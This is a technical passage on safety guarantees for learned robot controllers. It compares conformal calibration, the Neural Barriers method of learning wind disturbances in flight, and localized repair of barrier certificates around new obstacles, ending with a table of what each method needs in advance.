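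Calibrating on the student's own runs would be simpler. The engineer picks a reserve W, trains the student to satisfy the robust condition with that reserve, and stops training. Since the controller no longer changes, ordinary conformal prediction applies. If the calibrated bound is at most W and someone has verified that the student satisfies the robust condition, the student is safe in the stated share of runs. Every retrained version needs new runs on the real robots, which have no guarantee during those runs.

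Neither approach covers a change in the weather. If the engineer calibrates on calm days and the robots then fly in a storm, the calm runs and the storm runs are not exchangeable, even though the controller is the same.

### Learning the disturbance during flight

Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, estimate the disturbance while the robot is moving. Their controller has three parts that run at different speeds:

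- A neural network learns the difference between the real motion and the model. It predicts the next states, compares them with the measured ones, and is replaced by a newly trained version twice a second.
- Conformal prediction estimates the network's remaining error ten times a second. It uses only data recorded after the network's training data and gives recent measurements more weight.
- A high-order CBF filter corrects the desired action 100 times a second. It adds the predicted disturbance to the model and reserves enough control for the remaining error.

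The desired action could come from a distilled student. While the network is inaccurate, the reserve is large and the robot keeps its distance. The reserve shrinks as the network's predictions improve.

The robot cannot measure the disturbance directly, only its own state. In the simpler version, Pan and colleagues estimate the disturbance from the change in the state between two measurements, which is an approximation. For a bound without this approximation, they prove that if the predicted state is within q of the real one with sufficient probability, the error in the predicted disturbance is at most

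½(L_t·l_t + L_h·l_h) + (L_h + 2)·q.

L_t and L_h are the Lipschitz constants of the true and the learned disturbance, and l_t and l_h bound how fast the real and the predicted state change over time. An engineer can limit L_h through the network's design, but has to assume a value for L_t because the true disturbance is unknown.

The resulting probability applies to a single instant. The simulations set it at 60%, so the disturbance may lie outside its bound 40% of the time, which gives no useful guarantee for a whole run. Weighting recent data more heavily reduces the effect of changing conditions but doesn't remove it. In the simulations, the bound covered the disturbance less often than intended for about the first ten seconds.

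The simulated robot was acceleration-controlled and had to follow a circle entirely inside a spherical obstacle, so the filter had to intervene constantly. When the disturbance alternated between pulling the robot in and pushing it away, an older adaptive method left the robot inside the obstacle 42.5% of the time. Neural Barriers had no violations in ten trials and kept the robot an average of 0.36 m from the surface, compared with 1.59 m for a robust filter that did not learn. This lack of violations is plausible even at a level of only 60%, because a disturbance that briefly exceeds its bound only pushes the robot slightly towards the edge. With the proven bound, the average distance was 2.62 m, which was more cautious than the filter that did not learn.

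Pan and colleagues also flew a 38 g quadrotor around two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind, using the approximate bound at a level of 90%. Across four versions of their method, the drone was closer than the required distance 0.38 to 1.43% of the time. With the robust filter without learning, it was too close only 0.06% of the time, but it stayed 0.27 m from the edge on average instead of 0.12 to 0.18 m. With two older adaptive filters, it was too close about 53% of the time. The version that began learning after only 4.2 s of data came about 12 cm too close at its worst.

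The method models the disturbance as a function of the state, so it suits wind or the steady downward pull of a payload better than a worn motor, whose error depends on the commanded action.

### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

A new obstacle is easy to handle if the barrier function is a distance. In the arena, each robot adds another barrier function h as soon as it senses the obstacle, and a student controller that takes nearby obstacles as input can react to it. A certificate learned for a fixed map has no term for the new obstacle, so it becomes invalid.

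Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, replace the certificate only near the obstacle. They draw a box around it, by default five times as wide as the obstacle, and keep the old controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, they try three repairs in turn:

1. They keep the controller and reuse an existing certificate network, changing only its last layer. The conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so they can solve for the weights with a linear program. The program checks a grid of states, with an extra allowance based on Lipschitz constants for the states in between.
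2. If that fails, they also adjust the controller inside the box to reduce the remaining violations.
3. If that fails too, they retrain both the controller and the certificate inside the box.

The two certificates must also fit together at the border of the box. They count negative values as safe, but with the sign convention used here, a step into the box must satisfy

c·h_new(next) ≥ λ·h_old(now),

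where c is a positive scaling factor and λ, between 0 and 1, plays the role of 1 − αΔt. A similar condition applies to steps out of the box. The value then stays nonnegative when the system switches certificates.

The method was tested on four small simulated systems, including a pendulum and a car on a hill, with five obstacles added to each, one after another. All 20 repairs succeeded, and 15 needed only the first stage. Repairs took 50 to 932 s for the first obstacle in each system and 11 to 86 s for later ones, with an average of about 99 s over all 20. Retraining from scratch succeeded within two hours for only three of the 20 obstacles, and took 1,114 to 1,516 s in those cases.

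After the repair, all 200 runs in each setting succeeded with up to three added obstacles. A shielding method, which checks and corrects actions at run time, succeeded in 97 to 100% of runs. It also took more total computing time because it had to intervene again whenever the system came near an obstacle.

Lv and colleagues do not describe a way to protect the system until the repair is finished. A robot moving at 2 m/s covers 22 m in 11 s, more than twice the width of the arena, so it would need a fallback. Velocity-controlled robots can stop. Acceleration-controlled robots can brake if they detect the obstacle early enough, or follow a stored plan that ends at rest and avoids the obstacle. A filter based on the distance to the new obstacle would let the robots keep working. But such a filter would already keep them safe, so the repair would mainly save computation and avoid unnecessary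 corrections.

The method would also be difficult to apply to a team. The smallest obstacle in the arena is 0.8 m wide, so its default box would be 4 m wide. Boxes around several obstacles would soon overlap, and the proof for multiple repairs holds only if the system never steps directly from one box into another. Lv and colleagues suggest merging obstacles that are too close together. A certificate for the whole team would again need a grid over joint states.

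### What each guarantee needs in advance

All of these guarantees require a controller that satisfies the relevant barrier condition, either because a filter enforces it or because someone has verified the student. They differ in what else the engineer must know:

| Method | Needed in advance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Robust condition with a fixed bound | A true upper bound on the disturbance | Every run is safe |
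| Conformal bound for a fixed controller | Runs of that controller under the same conditions | A stated share of runs is safe |
| Policy updates (Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues) | Runs of the previous controller, and Lipschitz constants of the robot, the model and the controllers | A stated share of the new controller's runs is safe, with stated confidence |
| Neural Barriers (Pan and colleagues) | Lipschitz constants of the disturbance and limits on how fast the state changes | The error bound holds at each instant with a stated probability |
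| Certificate repair (Lv and colleagues) | An exact model, its Lipschitz constants, a valid old certificate and the obstacle's outline | Every run is safe once the repair is finished |

When conditions change, only the fixed bound protects the robots immediately, and only if the engineer allowed for a change that large. The conformal methods need new runs under the new conditions, Neural Barriers needs several seconds of flight data, and certificate repair needs time to compute. Meanwhile, the robots must rely on a generous fixed reserve or stop.
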